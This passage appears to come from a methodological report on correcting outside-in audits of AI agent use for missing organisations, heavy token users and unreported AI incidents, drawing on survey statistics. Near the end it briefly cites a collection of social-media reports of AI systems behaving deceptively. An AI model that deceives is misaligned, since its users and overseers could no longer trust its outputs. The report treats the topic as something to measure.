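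Some refusals are avoidable. An organisation that treats its agents as a trade secret may answer a confidential question if the result will appear only in a total. *Survey estimation under informative nonresponse with follow up* describes sending the subsample a questionnaire with only a few key questions when assuming that data are missing at random seems unjustified. The invented audit would need to ask only whether the organisation had at least one AI agent in regular use on 30 June 2026. Naming the date keeps later growth out of the answer.

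The codes for why each organisation is missing help the auditor choose a method for measuring it. A person with an ordinary browser can open many of the 30 websites that blocked the scanner, and a translator can read the documents of the five organisations that the auditor excluded because of language. Neither step requires the organisations' cooperation. The auditor probably needs to interview the 25 organisations whose agents would not be visible from outside, and the audit is then no longer purely outside-in. The auditor should report which method produced each reading.

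The auditor should also ask the question of some organisations that the audit has already measured, because a questionnaire and a web search may not detect the same things. If 32 of the 320 recorded non-users are asked and two turn out to use agents, then about 20 of the 320 probably do, which would raise the overall rate by four percentage points. Without this check, an auditor might attribute a difference to missing organisations when it comes from the measurement method.

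### Varying the effort at random

Researchers can also learn about non-respondents by randomly varying how hard they try to get replies. If replying had nothing to do with the answers, people offered a large reward would give the same average answers as people offered none. A difference between the groups is evidence of bias.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) applied this test to a Norwegian survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown of 2020. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of 10,000 adults, contacting most of them online, and varied their chance of winning a card worth about $110 from zero to 10%. Government records showed the true earnings and employment of everyone in the sample, including people who never replied.

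Participation rose from 45.7% among people offered no reward to about 52% among those offered the two highest chances of one. An estimated 32% of the extra participants had lost their jobs or been furloughed, compared with 3% of those who would have replied anyway. The two groups did not differ significantly in age, gender, schooling or immigration status, so an analyst who reweighted on those characteristics would have missed the difference.

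The higher reward also made the survey less accurate on some measures. The estimate of average earnings before the lockdown was 18% too high among people offered nothing and 30% too high among those offered the most. Extra effort to get responses doesn't always reduce bias, but the difference between the groups shows that bias exists.

To apply the idea to the invented audit, suppose the auditor splits the list at random into two halves of 250. One half gets an ordinary scan, which measures 200 organisations, including 40 users. The other half also gets a search by hand, and the auditor measures 215, including 50 users. The extra effort added 15 organisations, 10 of them users, so the rate among the extra organisations is:

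(50/250 − 40/250) / (215/250 − 200/250) = 0.04 / 0.06 = 67%

This estimate is far above the 20% among organisations that the ordinary scan measures, but it is very noisy. The measured rates in the two halves are 20% and 23.3%, and with so few organisations a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. Even with 10,000 people, Dutz and colleagues estimated that 102% of the extra participants had been employed before the lockdown, which is impossible.

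An auditor can get a better estimate for the same money by running the ordinary scan on all 500 organisations first, then searching by hand for a random half of the 100 it missed. The auditor would then see the 15 extra organisations directly instead of inferring their rate from a difference between two halves. In a reward experiment, by contrast, nobody can observe how a person offered a large reward would have behaved without one.

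These organisations represent 6% of the list, because a search of all 100 missed organisations would have found about 30. Two thirds of them use agents, which adds four points to the 16% already found. Agent use at the other 70 is still unknown, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 20% to 34%.

### Extending the trend to organisations never measured

To get a single figure, the auditor has to assume something about the last 70 organisations. One option is to rank the list from easiest to hardest to measure and assume that the chance of using agents changes in a straight line along the ranking. In the example, the easiest 80% of organisations have an average rate of 20%, and the next 6%, which the hand search found, have a rate of 67%. A straight line through these two averages gives a rate of 31% for the whole list. This is three points too high, because the line keeps rising but only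 57% of the last 70 use agents.

Dutz and colleagues found much larger errors. The true employment rate before the lockdown was 57%. Without assumptions about non-respondents, the survey data were consistent with any rate from 30% to 83%, and using the random rewards only narrowed the range to 34%–83%. A straight-line model gave an estimate of 77%. Even a milder assumption, that earnings rise or fall steadily with reluctance to reply, put average monthly earnings between 5,813 and 8,463 dollars, when the true figure was 3,096 dollars.

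Dutz and colleagues attribute these failures to two kinds of non-respondent. Some people saw the invitation but declined because the reward was too small, and they tended to earn more than the participants. Others never saw it, and they tended to earn less. Larger rewards can persuade only the people who declined, so extending the trend across reward levels to everybody who didn't reply pushes the estimate in the wrong direction. When Dutz and colleagues also used the timing of reminder emails in a model with both kinds of non-respondent, the results were narrower and closer to the truth.

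Audits also miss organisations for different reasons. Scanning from a different network may reach organisations whose security systems block data-centre traffic, but it provides no information about organisations that run agents behind a login. An auditor who extends a trend should do so separately for each code, and should not use blocked organisations to predict those whose agents can't be seen from outside.

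### Using the number of attempts

Many audits scan the same websites more than once, so their records already show which organisations were harder to measure. Suppose the 400 measured organisations in the invented audit came from two scans.

| | Users of agents | Non-users | Share using agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured at the first scan | 60 | 268 | 18.3% |
| Measured at the second scan | 20 | 52 | 27.8% |
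| Never measured (unknown to the auditor) | 60 | 40 | 60% |

The oldest shortcut is to assume that organisations never measured resemble the last ones reached. This puts the rate among missed organisations at 27.8% and the overall rate at 21.6%. *A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) uses the difference between early and late respondents to estimate the difference between late respondents and people who never reply. If the rate rises by the same 9.5 points again, it is 37.3% among missed organisations and 23.5% overall.

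Extrapolation of this kind has some support. *Estimating Nonresponse Bias in Mail Surveys* tested it on published mail surveys and found that it predicted the direction of the bias and substantially improved estimates of its size. But *A stableness of resistance model for nonresponse adjustment with callback data* (Miao, Li and Sun, 2021) reports conflicting evidence on survey researchers' decades-old assumption that late respondents resemble people who never respond.

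Alho's *Adjusting for nonresponse bias using logistic regression* (1990) proposed a more careful model. At attempt *k*, the log of the odds of measuring an organisation that earlier attempts missed is:

*α*ₖ + *β* × known characteristics + *γ* × (1 if it uses agents, 0 if not)

The starting level *α*ₖ can change from one attempt to the next, but *β* and *γ* stay the same. AI use therefore multiplies the odds of being measured by the same factor at every attempt.

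Miao and colleagues explain why the auditor needs this restriction. For a yes-or-no outcome and two attempts, there are five unknowns: the true rate, and the chances of measuring a user and a non-user at each attempt. The records supply only four numbers, the counts of users and non-users measured at each attempt, so the auditor holds *γ* constant to remove one unknown.

The auditor can then solve for the number of missed users, *m*. Before the first scan succeeded with anybody, there were 60 + 20 + *m* users and 268 + 52 + (100 − *m*) non-users. Setting the odds ratio at the first scan equal to the odds ratio at the second gives:

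[60 / (20 + *m*)] / [268 / (152 − *m*)] = [20 / *m*] / [52 / (100 − *m*)]

The solution is *m* ≈ 60, which gives an overall rate of 28%. At each scan, the odds of measuring a user were about a quarter of the odds of measuring a non-user.

The result is exactly right only because the invented counts satisfy the assumption. If the audit had recorded the same counts but missed only five users, the model would still give 28%, although the true rate would be 17%. The estimate also depends heavily on a few readings. If 17 rather than 20 of the 72 organisations measured at the second scan had used agents, the model would give 24%, and with 23 it would give 31%.

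Miao and colleagues relax the model by letting the effect of known characteristics change between attempts. They require only that the link between the outcome and being measured stay the same over the first two attempts. They applied this to the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, where interviewers make up to about 30 attempts to reach a household. The results suggested that households with high housing costs were less likely to respond. No data can test their assumption either, but they consider it more plausible when the attempts are close together.

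The model also requires every organisation to have some chance of being measured at each attempt. An organisation whose website is sometimes down meets this condition, but one whose agents all run behind a login does not. The method therefore suits the 40 blocked and unreachable organisations in the invented audit better than the rest.

### Selection models

A selection model estimates AI use and the chance of being measured together. The standard version comes from the economist James Heckman. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, developed a correction for such samples and applied it to a model of women's labour supply. In an audit's terms there are two equations:

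inclination to use agents = *a* + *b* × known characteristics + *u*

ease of measurement = *c* + *d* × known characteristics + *e* × *z* + *v*

An organisation uses agents if its inclination is above zero, and the audit measures it if its ease of measurement is above zero. The terms *u* and *v* cover everything the auditor doesn't know about the organisation, and the model assumes they follow a joint normal distribution. The key quantity is their correlation, which is negative if unrecorded factors, such as a valuable in-house system, make an organisation both more likely to use agents and harder to measure.

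When the outcome is an amount, such as spending on AI, Heckman's method has three steps.

1. The auditor fits a probit regression to the whole list to estimate each organisation's chance of being measured.
2. For each measured organisation, the auditor calculates the average value of *v* among organisations that are equally easy to measure and that the audit did measure. An organisation that was unlikely to be measured but was measured anyway probably has a high *v*. The formula is the height of the normal curve divided by the probability of being measured.
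3. The auditor adds this number as an extra predictor in an ordinary regression of spending on known characteristics, using only the measured organisations. Its coefficient estimates the link between *u* and *v*, and the other coefficients are then free of selection bias if the assumptions hold.

For a yes-or-no outcome, the auditor fits both equations at once with a bivariate probit model, as Dutz and colleagues did.

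The correlation is difficult to estimate because the audit did not measure AI use among the organisations it missed. Without known characteristics or *z*, we know only two things from the invented audit: it measured 80% of the list, and 16% of the list are measured users. A correlation of zero fits both facts exactly and gives a 20% rate of AI use, but so do correlations of −0.3 (23.5%), −0.58 (28%) and −0.9 (almost 35%).

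Gomes, Radice and colleagues explain in *Copula selection models for non-Gaussian responses that are missing not at random* that such models typically have no unique solution without further assumptions, for example about the shape of the distribution. If the auditor adds known characteristics but no *z*, the software will usually still return a correlation, but the estimate will depend on the assumed normal curve. An auditor can easily do this by accident, because the free package described in Toomet and Henningsen's *Sample Selection Models in R* (2008) fits these models.

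#### Finding a variable that affects only measurement

The variable *z* must affect whether the audit measures an organisation but be unrelated to whether the organisation uses agents. The auditor can check the effect on measurement by comparing the share of organisations measured at different values of *z*. The auditor can't prove from the records that *z* is unrelated to agent use, so it is best to assign *z* at random.

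The day of the scan could serve as an instrument if the auditor scans the organisations in random order. If the scanner instead works sector by sector, a network fault on Monday might affect all the banks. The day must also make a real difference to the number of websites that respond, and in many audits it won't.

The scanner's vantage point, meaning the network or country it connects from, is more promising. Chen and colleagues found that refusals varied with the scanner's network, and Gundelach and colleagues found that they varied with its browser configuration. An auditor could randomly assign each organisation to one of two networks or configurations, then check that the two groups have similar sectors, sizes and job adverts.

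The company that hosts or delivers a website may be a poor choice for *z*, even though it strongly affects blocking and is easy to look up. Organisations choose their providers, and the choice may be related to their size, budget or technical skill, which are also related to AI use. The invented audit measured 65% of organisations behind providers that block many scanners and 85% of the others, and 20% of the measured organisations in each group used agents. Because these rates are equal, a selection model that used the provider as *z* would estimate a correlation of zero between being measured and using AI, and return the headline rate of 20%.

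The measured data would not reveal the mistake. If 60% of the missed organisations in each group use agents, the true rates of agent use are 34% behind the blocking providers and 26% elsewhere. The higher rate behind those providers cancels out the effect of missing more users there.

#### How fragile the estimates are

A valid *z* does not guarantee a good estimate. If the auditor uses the randomly assigned hand search described above as *z*, the bivariate probit model gives a correlation of about −0.77 and a rate of 32%, four points above the truth, because the model's normal curve was the wrong shape for the organisations the search never reached. In the Norwegian survey, the rewards were random, but the Heckman model put employment before the lockdown at 83%, when the true figure was 57%. That was the largest error among the single estimates described here.

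In *Inference for Non‐random Samples*, Copas and Li (1997) added a parameter to simple statistical models for how far the sample departs from a random one, which is known to be zero in a randomised study. They examined how much they could learn about this parameter from the data, and how the conclusions changed when it was small but not zero. Allowing for such departures made the estimates more uncertain and weakened the evidence for treatment effects, sometimes substantially.

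Even a small correlation can matter in a large audit. In the version of the invented audit with 40,000 readings, a correlation of −0.1 between *u* and *v* moves the estimate to about 21%, outside the usual 95% interval. An auditor who uses a selection model should therefore publish the rate over a range of correlations, as in a sensitivity analysis, and treat the model's estimate as one point in that range.

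### Shadow variables

A shadow variable is related to AI use but, once AI use is known, doesn't help predict whether an organisation is measured. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) also uses the term "nonresponse instrument" for it. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) gives the example of a parent's report on a child, which can be a shadow variable when the teacher's assessment is missing. The parent's report should agree closely with the teacher's view but shouldn't affect whether the teacher filled in the form.

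An auditor needs a similar second opinion on all 500 organisations. Suppose the auditor collects trade-press articles, conference programmes and AI vendors' case studies, and asks a language model whether any of these texts describes an agent in use at each organisation. A flag from the model doesn't establish that an organisation uses an agent, because the text might describe a plan or a pilot that ended. The model flags 60 of the 80 measured users (75%), 32 of the 320 measured non-users (10%) and 49 of the 100 missed organisations.

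If the flag is a valid shadow variable, the model also flags 75% of the missed users and 10% of the missed non-users. The number of missed users, *m*, then follows from one equation:

0.75 × *m* + 0.10 × (100 − *m*) = 49

The solution is *m* = 60, so the overall rate is 28%. The method can correct for the flag's mistakes because their frequency is known from the measured organisations.

The equation sometimes reveals a bad choice of shadow variable. In the invented audit, half of the measured users advertise for AI engineers, as do 11% of the measured non-users and 55 of the 100 missed organisations. The same calculation gives 113 users among those 100, which is impossible. Splitting the list by sector doesn't help, since it gives 54 users among the 50 missed organisations in technology and finance. Job adverts must therefore be linked to being missed in some way other than through agent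 use, so they fail as a shadow variable, although they were useful for reweighting.

#### Measurements made from text

*AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* proposes using language models to build shadow variables from text. The paper calls these variables "weak" because they don't have to determine the missing answers completely, and when they don't, the method gives a range. For a yes-or-no question such as whether an organisation uses agents, any valid flag that is more common among users than non-users gives a single figure. An auditor who graded organisations on five levels of AI adoption, as Yu and colleagues did, would generally get a range from a yes-or-no flag.

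The paper tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. Human annotators had rated every conversation from 1 to 5, so the true average was known. Language models simulating customers determined which ratings would go missing, and language models given other prompts assessed the conversations. The range for the mean rating was on average 0.23 points wide with these assessments and 2.05 points wide without them.

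That figure comes from simulated customers, and real ones may decide whether to leave a rating for reasons that also show up in a conversation. In the test, the best results came from prompts that asked the model to take the view of a neutral auditor and answer a narrow factual question, such as whether the problem was solved. Descriptions of the customer's personality can help predict the rating, but can also carry information about whether that customer would respond. An auditor should similarly ask whether a text describes an agent carrying out a task, not whether the organisation seems advanced in AI.

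#### When the assumption fails

Secrecy is the main danger for an AI audit, because an organisation that keeps its agents off its website may also keep them out of the trade press. If the language model flagged only half of the missed users instead of 75%, it would flag 34 missed organisations. The equation would then give 37 users and an overall rate of 23.4%, no better than reweighting by sector. Texts that organisations don't control, such as news reports based on interviews with former staff, are less vulnerable to this error than vendor case studies, which usually need the customer's approval.

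A variable that directly affects whether the audit succeeds cannot serve as a shadow variable. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalysed a credit-scoring study in which the lender's decisions determined whose repayment data existed. The lender had based those decisions on the available characteristics, so none of them could serve as a shadow variable. The same was true of a second, much larger application. By the same logic, a website's provider cannot be the shadow variable in an audit, because the provider's software determines whether the scanner is blocked.

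A valid shadow variable can also be too weak to be useful. Bücker shows that the range of values the data can't reject widens without limit as the variable's strength approaches zero. In the invented audit, each extra flag among the missed organisations adds about 1.5 users to the estimate, or 0.3 percentage points to the rate. If the model flagged 40% of users and 30% of non-users, each extra flag would add 10 users, or two points, and a few misread articles would determine the result.

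An auditor can also allow for a small violation of the assumption. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* limits how much the odds of being missed can vary with the flag among organisations with the same AI use, then recalculates the range under wider limits. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* also recommends a sensitivity analysis when nobody knows the subject well enough to justify the shadow variable.

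### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the auditor can still find out about the missed organisations.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Main cost | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random follow-up | A route that reaches nearly everyone in a small sample | Staff time for each organisation | Heavy users may refuse |
| Extra effort for a random part of the list | A stronger search that measures some more organisations | Staff time or a second scanning tool | Organisations that no search reaches |
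| Number of attempts | Records of at least two scans | Very little if the records exist | AI use may affect later attempts differently |
| Selection model | A randomly assigned variable that changes who is measured | Planning before the scan | The assumed normal curve |
| Shadow variable | Outside information on every organisation | Collecting and checking text | Secrecy that also affects the text |

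An auditor who can get answers from even ten missed organisations should start with a random follow-up. In the invented audit, ten complete answers give a margin of about six points without any assumption about why the organisations were missing. If the organisations are likely to refuse, the next best use of the money is to search by hand for a random part of the missed group, because this gives a narrower range even without assumptions about the organisations the search doesn't reach.

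The other three methods cost less, but they can be wrong without the data showing it. An audit with records of repeated scans can fit the attempt-based model at almost no cost and publish the result as one scenario. A selection model is worth fitting only if the auditor randomised something before the scan, and even then its result deserves less weight than a follow-up. A shadow variable suits an audit that can't contact anyone but has good independent text on every organisation on its list.

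A small follow-up is also the best check on a model of the missed organisations. In the shadow-variable example, the language model flagged 75% of measured users, so it should also have flagged about 11 of the 15 users found in the follow-up. If it flagged only five, the shadow-variable estimate is too low, and the auditor should use the follow-up's figure.

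## Correcting totals when a few organisations do most of the AI work

In the invented audit, a random follow-up of 25 organisations was enough to correct the share that use agents. A regulator may also want totals, such as how many tokens the 500 organisations process, how many agents they run or how much they spend on AI. The same follow-up could leave these badly wrong, because a handful of organisations can account for much of a total.

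A token is the unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Tokens are also a common unit for pricing. Anthropic (2025) charges companies that connect its models to their own software through its API (application programming interface) by the token rather than a flat subscription.

### A small change in the rate, a large one in the total

Suppose that 135 of the 140 agent users in the invented audit process 2 billion tokens a month each, and the other five process 40 billion each. Those five account for 200 billion of the 470 billion total, or 43%. If the audit had missed only them, the share of organisations using agents would have been 27.3% instead of 28%. If it had recorded them as non-users, the share would have been 27%. Because the five are 1% of the organisations, they can change a rate that counts each organisation once by at most one percentage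 point.

The audit actually missed 60 users. Suppose they include four of the five heaviest.

| How the auditor estimates the total | Tokens a month (billions) | Share of the true total |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the measured organisations | 198 | 42% |
| Scales that up from 400 organisations to 500 | 248 | 53% |
| Multiplies the true number of users by the average for measured users | 347 | 74% |

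Even if the auditor corrects the rate perfectly, as in the last row, the total is still 26% too low, because the measured users average 2.5 billion tokens and the missed users average 4.5 billion.

Worst-case bounds don't help either. A rate can't exceed 100%, but nothing in the readings limits how many tokens a missed organisation could process. We can therefore conclude only that the total is at least 198 billion tokens, with no upper limit.

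### The Pareto distribution

Economists often describe top incomes and wealth with a Pareto distribution, and an auditor can try the same for AI use. Under this distribution, among organisations that process at least a minimum amount *x*ₘ, the share that process more than *x* is (*x*ₘ/*x*)^α. The smaller α is, the larger the largest users' share of the total.

The share of the total held by the top fraction *q* of organisations takes three steps to work out.

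1. An organisation is in the top *q* if it uses more than *x*ₘ × *q*^(−1/α).
2. The average use above any level is that level times α/(α − 1), provided that α is greater than 1.
3. The top group's total is its number of organisations times its average. Dividing this by the total for everybody cancels *x*ₘ and α/(α − 1):

top share = *q* × *q*^(−1/α) = *q*^(1−1/α)

| α | Share of the total held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 10% |
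|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 46% |
| 1.2 | 46% | 68% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 81% |

An audit that missed the top 1% of organisations would lose the share of the total shown in the second column, but its rate would change by at most one percentage point in every row. The formula fails when α is 1 or less because the average is then infinite. It also applies to very large populations. On a list of a few hundred organisations, the top share can be far from these figures because it depends on the size of one or two of them.

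### How concentrated business AI use is

The best public evidence comes from AI companies' own records. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports more than a million business customers. Over 9,000 organisations had processed more than 10 billion tokens through OpenAI's API, and nearly 200 of those had processed more than 1 trillion.

These two counts are enough for a rough estimate of α. Raising the threshold 100-fold cut the number of organisations by a factor of 45, and 100^α equals 45 when α is about 0.83. The top-share formula does not work when α is below 1, but the counts still allow a cautious estimate of how concentrated usage is among the 9,000. If the organisations between the two thresholds follow the same curve, they average about 60 billion tokens each, or roughly 520 trillion together. The top 200 processed at least 200 trillion, so about 2% of the 9,000 organisations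 account for at least 28% of the tokens.

The estimate has serious limits. A Pareto curve can always be fitted to two points, so the counts can't show whether it is the right curve. The counts are also cumulative, which mixes heavy use with long use, and they cover only one provider.

Anthropic's revenue is concentrated too. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that two unnamed customers each supplied about 12% of its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. An audit of spending on Anthropic's models that left out those two customers would miss about a quarter of the total. According to the article, some investors guess that the two are the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, though this is unconfirmed. If they are right, much of the use belongs to the many companies whose programmers work with those tools.

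The gap between firms is also growing. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user. In June 2026, the top 10% generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as the middle 10%, up from 2.6 times in January. If use per person followed a Pareto distribution across these firms, the ratios would correspond to an α of about 3 in January and 1.5 in June. These ratios compare use per person, so they don't show the top firms' share of total use.

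*The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) covers a much smaller sample of 39 organisations, whose spending over 120 days ranged from $85 to $118,000. Many of them had joined a public leaderboard for users of AI coding tools, and organisations that volunteer for one are unlikely to be typical. Of the 39, 20 had only one account.

### How researchers correct for missing rich households

Rich households are less likely to answer surveys, and they have a large share of all income and wealth. Lustig's *The "Missing Rich" in Household Surveys* reviews two kinds of correction. One reweights the households in the survey, and the other replaces the survey's data on the richest households with data from other sources.

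Korinek, Mistiaen and Ravallion developed a reweighting method that uses differences in response rates between places. Ravallion explains in *Rich non-responders in surveys* that the method estimates how a household's chance of responding varies with its income. The survey office doesn't know the incomes of households that refused, but it knows how many households it contacted in each area. The researchers weight each respondent by one divided by its chance of responding, and look for a curve relating that chance to income that makes the weights in each area add up to the number contacted there.

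In the US Current Population Survey, the estimated chance of responding fell from at least 95% in the poorest tenth of households to 50% in the richest tenth, and to under 20% among top incomes. Correcting for this added about 0.05 to the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (all households are equal) to 1 (one household has everything). Later estimates for 2016 to 2018 raised the index from 0.46 to 0.53. Poverty measures barely changed. Similarly, missing the five heaviest users barely changes an audit's estimate of the share of organisations using agents.

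The method assumes that location affects the response rate only through income and the other characteristics in the model. An auditor might use sectors in place of areas, and the invented audit shows the danger. Let each measured user count as *u* organisations and each measured non-user as *n*. The weights must reproduce the number of listed organisations in both sector groups:

30*u* + 20*n* = 100 (technology and finance)

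50*u* + 300*n* = 400 (other sectors)

The solution is *u* = 2.75 and *n* = 0.875, which implies 220 users, or 44% of the list, but the worst-case bounds allow at most 36%. The method fails because an organisation's chance of being measured depends on its sector, even among agent users. The audit measured 40% of agent users in technology and finance but 77% of those elsewhere. With other numbers, the same mistake could produce a believable answer.

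It also requires at least some rich households in the sample. When the sample has none, researchers use outside data. Vermeulen (2018), in *How Fat is the Top Tail of the Wealth Distribution?*, added billionaires from the Forbes list to household surveys in the United States, the United Kingdom and nine euro area countries, and estimated a Pareto tail from the combined data. In simulations, adding only a few extreme observations removed the downward bias in the estimated top wealth shares.

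*Looking for the missing rich* (Bach, Thiemann and Zucco, 2018) repeated the exercise with longer national rich lists. The table gives results for the first wave of the survey, carried out between 2008 and 2011.

| Country | Survey response rate | Top 1% share of wealth, survey alone | With national rich lists | Vermeulen's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19% | 24% | 31% | 32–34% |
| France | 69% | 18% | 22% | 19–21% |
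| Spain | 57% | 15% | 19% | 15–17% |

The survey's design helps explain why the German figure moved most. France and Spain used tax information on wealth to identify rich households in advance, and French households had to take part. Germany could only target high-income municipalities. The choice of rich list also mattered, especially in Spain, where the Forbes list supplied 12 fortunes and a national newspaper's list supplied 74.

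### Measuring every likely heavy user

Auditors should probably list the likely heaviest users before the scan and then get a reading from each of them, by interview if necessary. Business surveys often treat their largest firms this way, because a random sample is likely to miss them. Dalitz points out in *Estimating Wealth Distribution Top Tail and Inequality* that random sampling is very unlikely to represent the rare values at the top, even when no one refuses to respond.

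The follow-up covers 25 of the 100 missed organisations, so each one's token count is multiplied by four. Finding one of the four missing heavy users therefore adds 160 billion tokens to the estimate.

| Heavy users in the follow-up sample | Chance | Estimated total (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 315 |
| One | 43% | 470 |
| Two | 21% | 625 |

If the auditor instead measures all four heavy users and a random 21 of the other 96, those four contribute no sampling error. The other 96 each process about 2 billion tokens, so which ones are sampled makes much less difference.

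It is hard to know which organisations to name. Headcount is a reasonable start but can mislead. Chatterji and colleagues found that larger adopters of ChatGPT Enterprise used it less per employee. The most intensive users tended to have a higher market value per employee, which suggests ranking candidates on that as well. Companies that build products on AI models also belong on the list, however small their staff. An auditor who can conduct 30 interviews should name more than the five obvious candidates, since leaving out one 40-billion-token user lowers the total by 9%.

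### Checking against outside totals

Vendors' figures can show how much an audit has missed. Suppose the vendors told a regulator, in confidence, that the 500 organisations bought 420 billion tokens in the month. The audit found 198 billion, so the organisations it missed used at least 222 billion. The vendors' figure raises the minimum total to 420 billion but doesn't set a maximum, because organisations also run models on their own machines. In this example, those models process the remaining 50 billion tokens.

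Public totals rarely match an audit's list this closely. OpenAI's *next phase of enterprise AI* reports API traffic of more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion in a 30-day month. The invented list's 470 billion would be less than 0.1% of that. OpenRouter, which resells access to most major developers' models, publishes its traffic by model. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts OpenRouter's weekly traffic at 164 trillion tokens in October 2026, up from 12 billion in February 2024. Neither figure shows which organisations used the tokens.

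Each outside measure also has its own bias. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) notes that API spending leaves out in-house models and doesn't adjust for falling prices. Reasoning models inflate token counts by generating long intermediate working, and the counts aren't uniform across providers.

Computing capacity is another possible check, because it sets a physical limit on the total. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) cites datasets from Epoch AI, a research group, on AI data centres and the users of AI chips. But much of the capacity belongs to cloud companies that rent it out, and some of it trains models instead of running agents.

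### Fitting a tail

An auditor who has measured a good number of heavy users can estimate the rest with a Pareto curve. The auditor picks a threshold, ranks the organisations above it by use, and plots the logarithm of rank against the logarithm of use. The points should fall roughly on a line whose slope is −α. The total above the threshold is then:

number of organisations above it × threshold × α/(α − 1)

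Take another list, on which 50 organisations process more than 2 billion tokens a month.

| α | Estimated total for the 50 organisations (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
| 1.5 | 300 |
| 1.2 | 600 |
| 1.1 | 1,100 |
| 1.05 | 2,100 |

Fifty readings are too few for a precise estimate of α. The standard error of the usual estimate is about α divided by the square root of the number of readings, so an estimate of 1.2 has a 95% interval from about 0.87 to 1.53. With α at 1.53, the total is 290 billion, and with α at 0.87 it has no finite value.

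Missing heavy users make the estimate worse in a way the plot won't show. Suppose the true α is 1.2 and the chance of being measured halves with every tenfold increase in use. The measured organisations will then follow a perfect Pareto curve with an α of 1.5, because the halving adds log₁₀ 2, or 0.3, to the exponent. The auditor would report that the top 1% hold 22% of the total when they hold 46%. Even if the auditor knew that 50 organisations were above the threshold, the estimated total would be half the true one.

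The best protection is to make sure the heaviest users are measured, since Vermeulen's simulations suggest that a few extreme readings can correct the fitted curve. Without those readings, an auditor could try the "rank correction" that Wildauer proposes in *Tracing the invisible rich* for tails that the data don't cover properly. The method needs no extra data source, and it produced top wealth shares close to those in the World Inequality Database. The auditor should also repeat the fit with several thresholds. *On top of the top* (2023) criticises earlier wealth estimates for choosing such settings arbitrarily.

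### Where the comparison with wealth breaks down

Researchers who study top incomes can compare their corrected surveys with tax records. Those records have flaws, such as evasion and favourable property valuations, but they cover people who never answer a survey. No government collects equivalent records of AI use, so an auditor can't check whether a fitted tail is accurate.

There is also no equivalent of the Forbes rich list for AI users. Vendors know who their largest customers are but mostly publish anonymous counts. The wealth lists are themselves rough. Bach and colleagues report that some people have asked to be taken off the German one, and they cite a comparison with US estate tax files in which the Forbes list overstated net worth by about 50%. A list of heavy AI users compiled from press releases would probably be worse, because a company can announce a large deployment that few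 of its staff use.

The evidence for a Pareto curve is much weaker for tokens than for wealth. Economists have decades of evidence that the curve approximates the top of the wealth distribution, but for AI use there are only a few vendor statistics. AI use also changes much faster than wealth. Chatterji and colleagues found that the output tokens of ChatGPT Enterprise customers grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and that about half of the growth came from firms that were already customers. An α estimated from last year's readings may be badly out of date.

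Ownership is also harder to assign. Bach and colleagues had to split some German fortunes among several households of one family. In an AI audit, a software company that buys tokens from a model developer and a bank that uses the company's product can both record the same tokens. The auditor needs to decide which organisation those tokens belong to before adding up the records, or the total will include them twice.

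## Correcting counts and rates of AI incidents

A regulator who knows how many organisations use AI agents may next ask how often those agents cause harm. The usual measure is a rate, which is the number of incidents divided by the number of deployments. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. In the invented audit, a deployment is an organisation on the list that uses agents.

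An outside-in audit undercounts both incidents and deployments. Many incidents never become public, and the audit found only 80 of the 140 deployments. Missing incidents make the rate of incidents per deployment too low, and missing deployments make it too high. The same organisations can cause both errors, because a bank that runs its agents behind a login can also fix their mistakes without the public finding out.

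Suppose the 140 organisations had 100 incidents in the year to 30 June 2026, and 40 of these reached a public incident database.

### The route into a database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to the 100 incidents, using invented examples and numbers.

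| Stage | What has to happen | How an incident can drop out | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | An agent underpays a few refunds and nobody checks | 85 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as the cause | Staff blame a typing error | 70 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record and it survives | The system overwrites its logs after a week | 60 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The bank compensates the customer privately | 45 |
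| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only article is in a language the editors don't read | 42 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The editors decide that nobody came to harm | 40 |

Most incidents can be lost even if each stage removes only a few, because the pass rates multiply. If 86% of incidents passed each of the six stages, only 40% would reach the end. In the table, three of the 60 lost incidents had a published report that the database overlooked, so a database that found every published report would hold about 43 incidents instead of 40.

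Mengesha and colleagues expect incident databases to include sudden, dramatic harm to English-speaking consumers who can make themselves heard, such as a shocking chatbot reply that spreads on social media. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and that no journalist ever writes about.

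Failures inside companies are also hard to see. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects posts on the social network X about AI systems behaving deceptively, notes that confidentiality may prevent professional developers from sharing transcripts. Less technical users may not realise what they saw was worth reporting. The true rate is almost certainly higher than the posts suggest, but estimating how much higher would require AI developers' internal monitoring data.

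### Who the databases leave out

Two of the best-known databases differ greatly in size. According to Mengesha and colleagues, in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to harm. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit news articles, and 123 named contributors supplied 84% of its submissions. The OECD monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories, and it may record one event twice if the articles appear more than four days apart.

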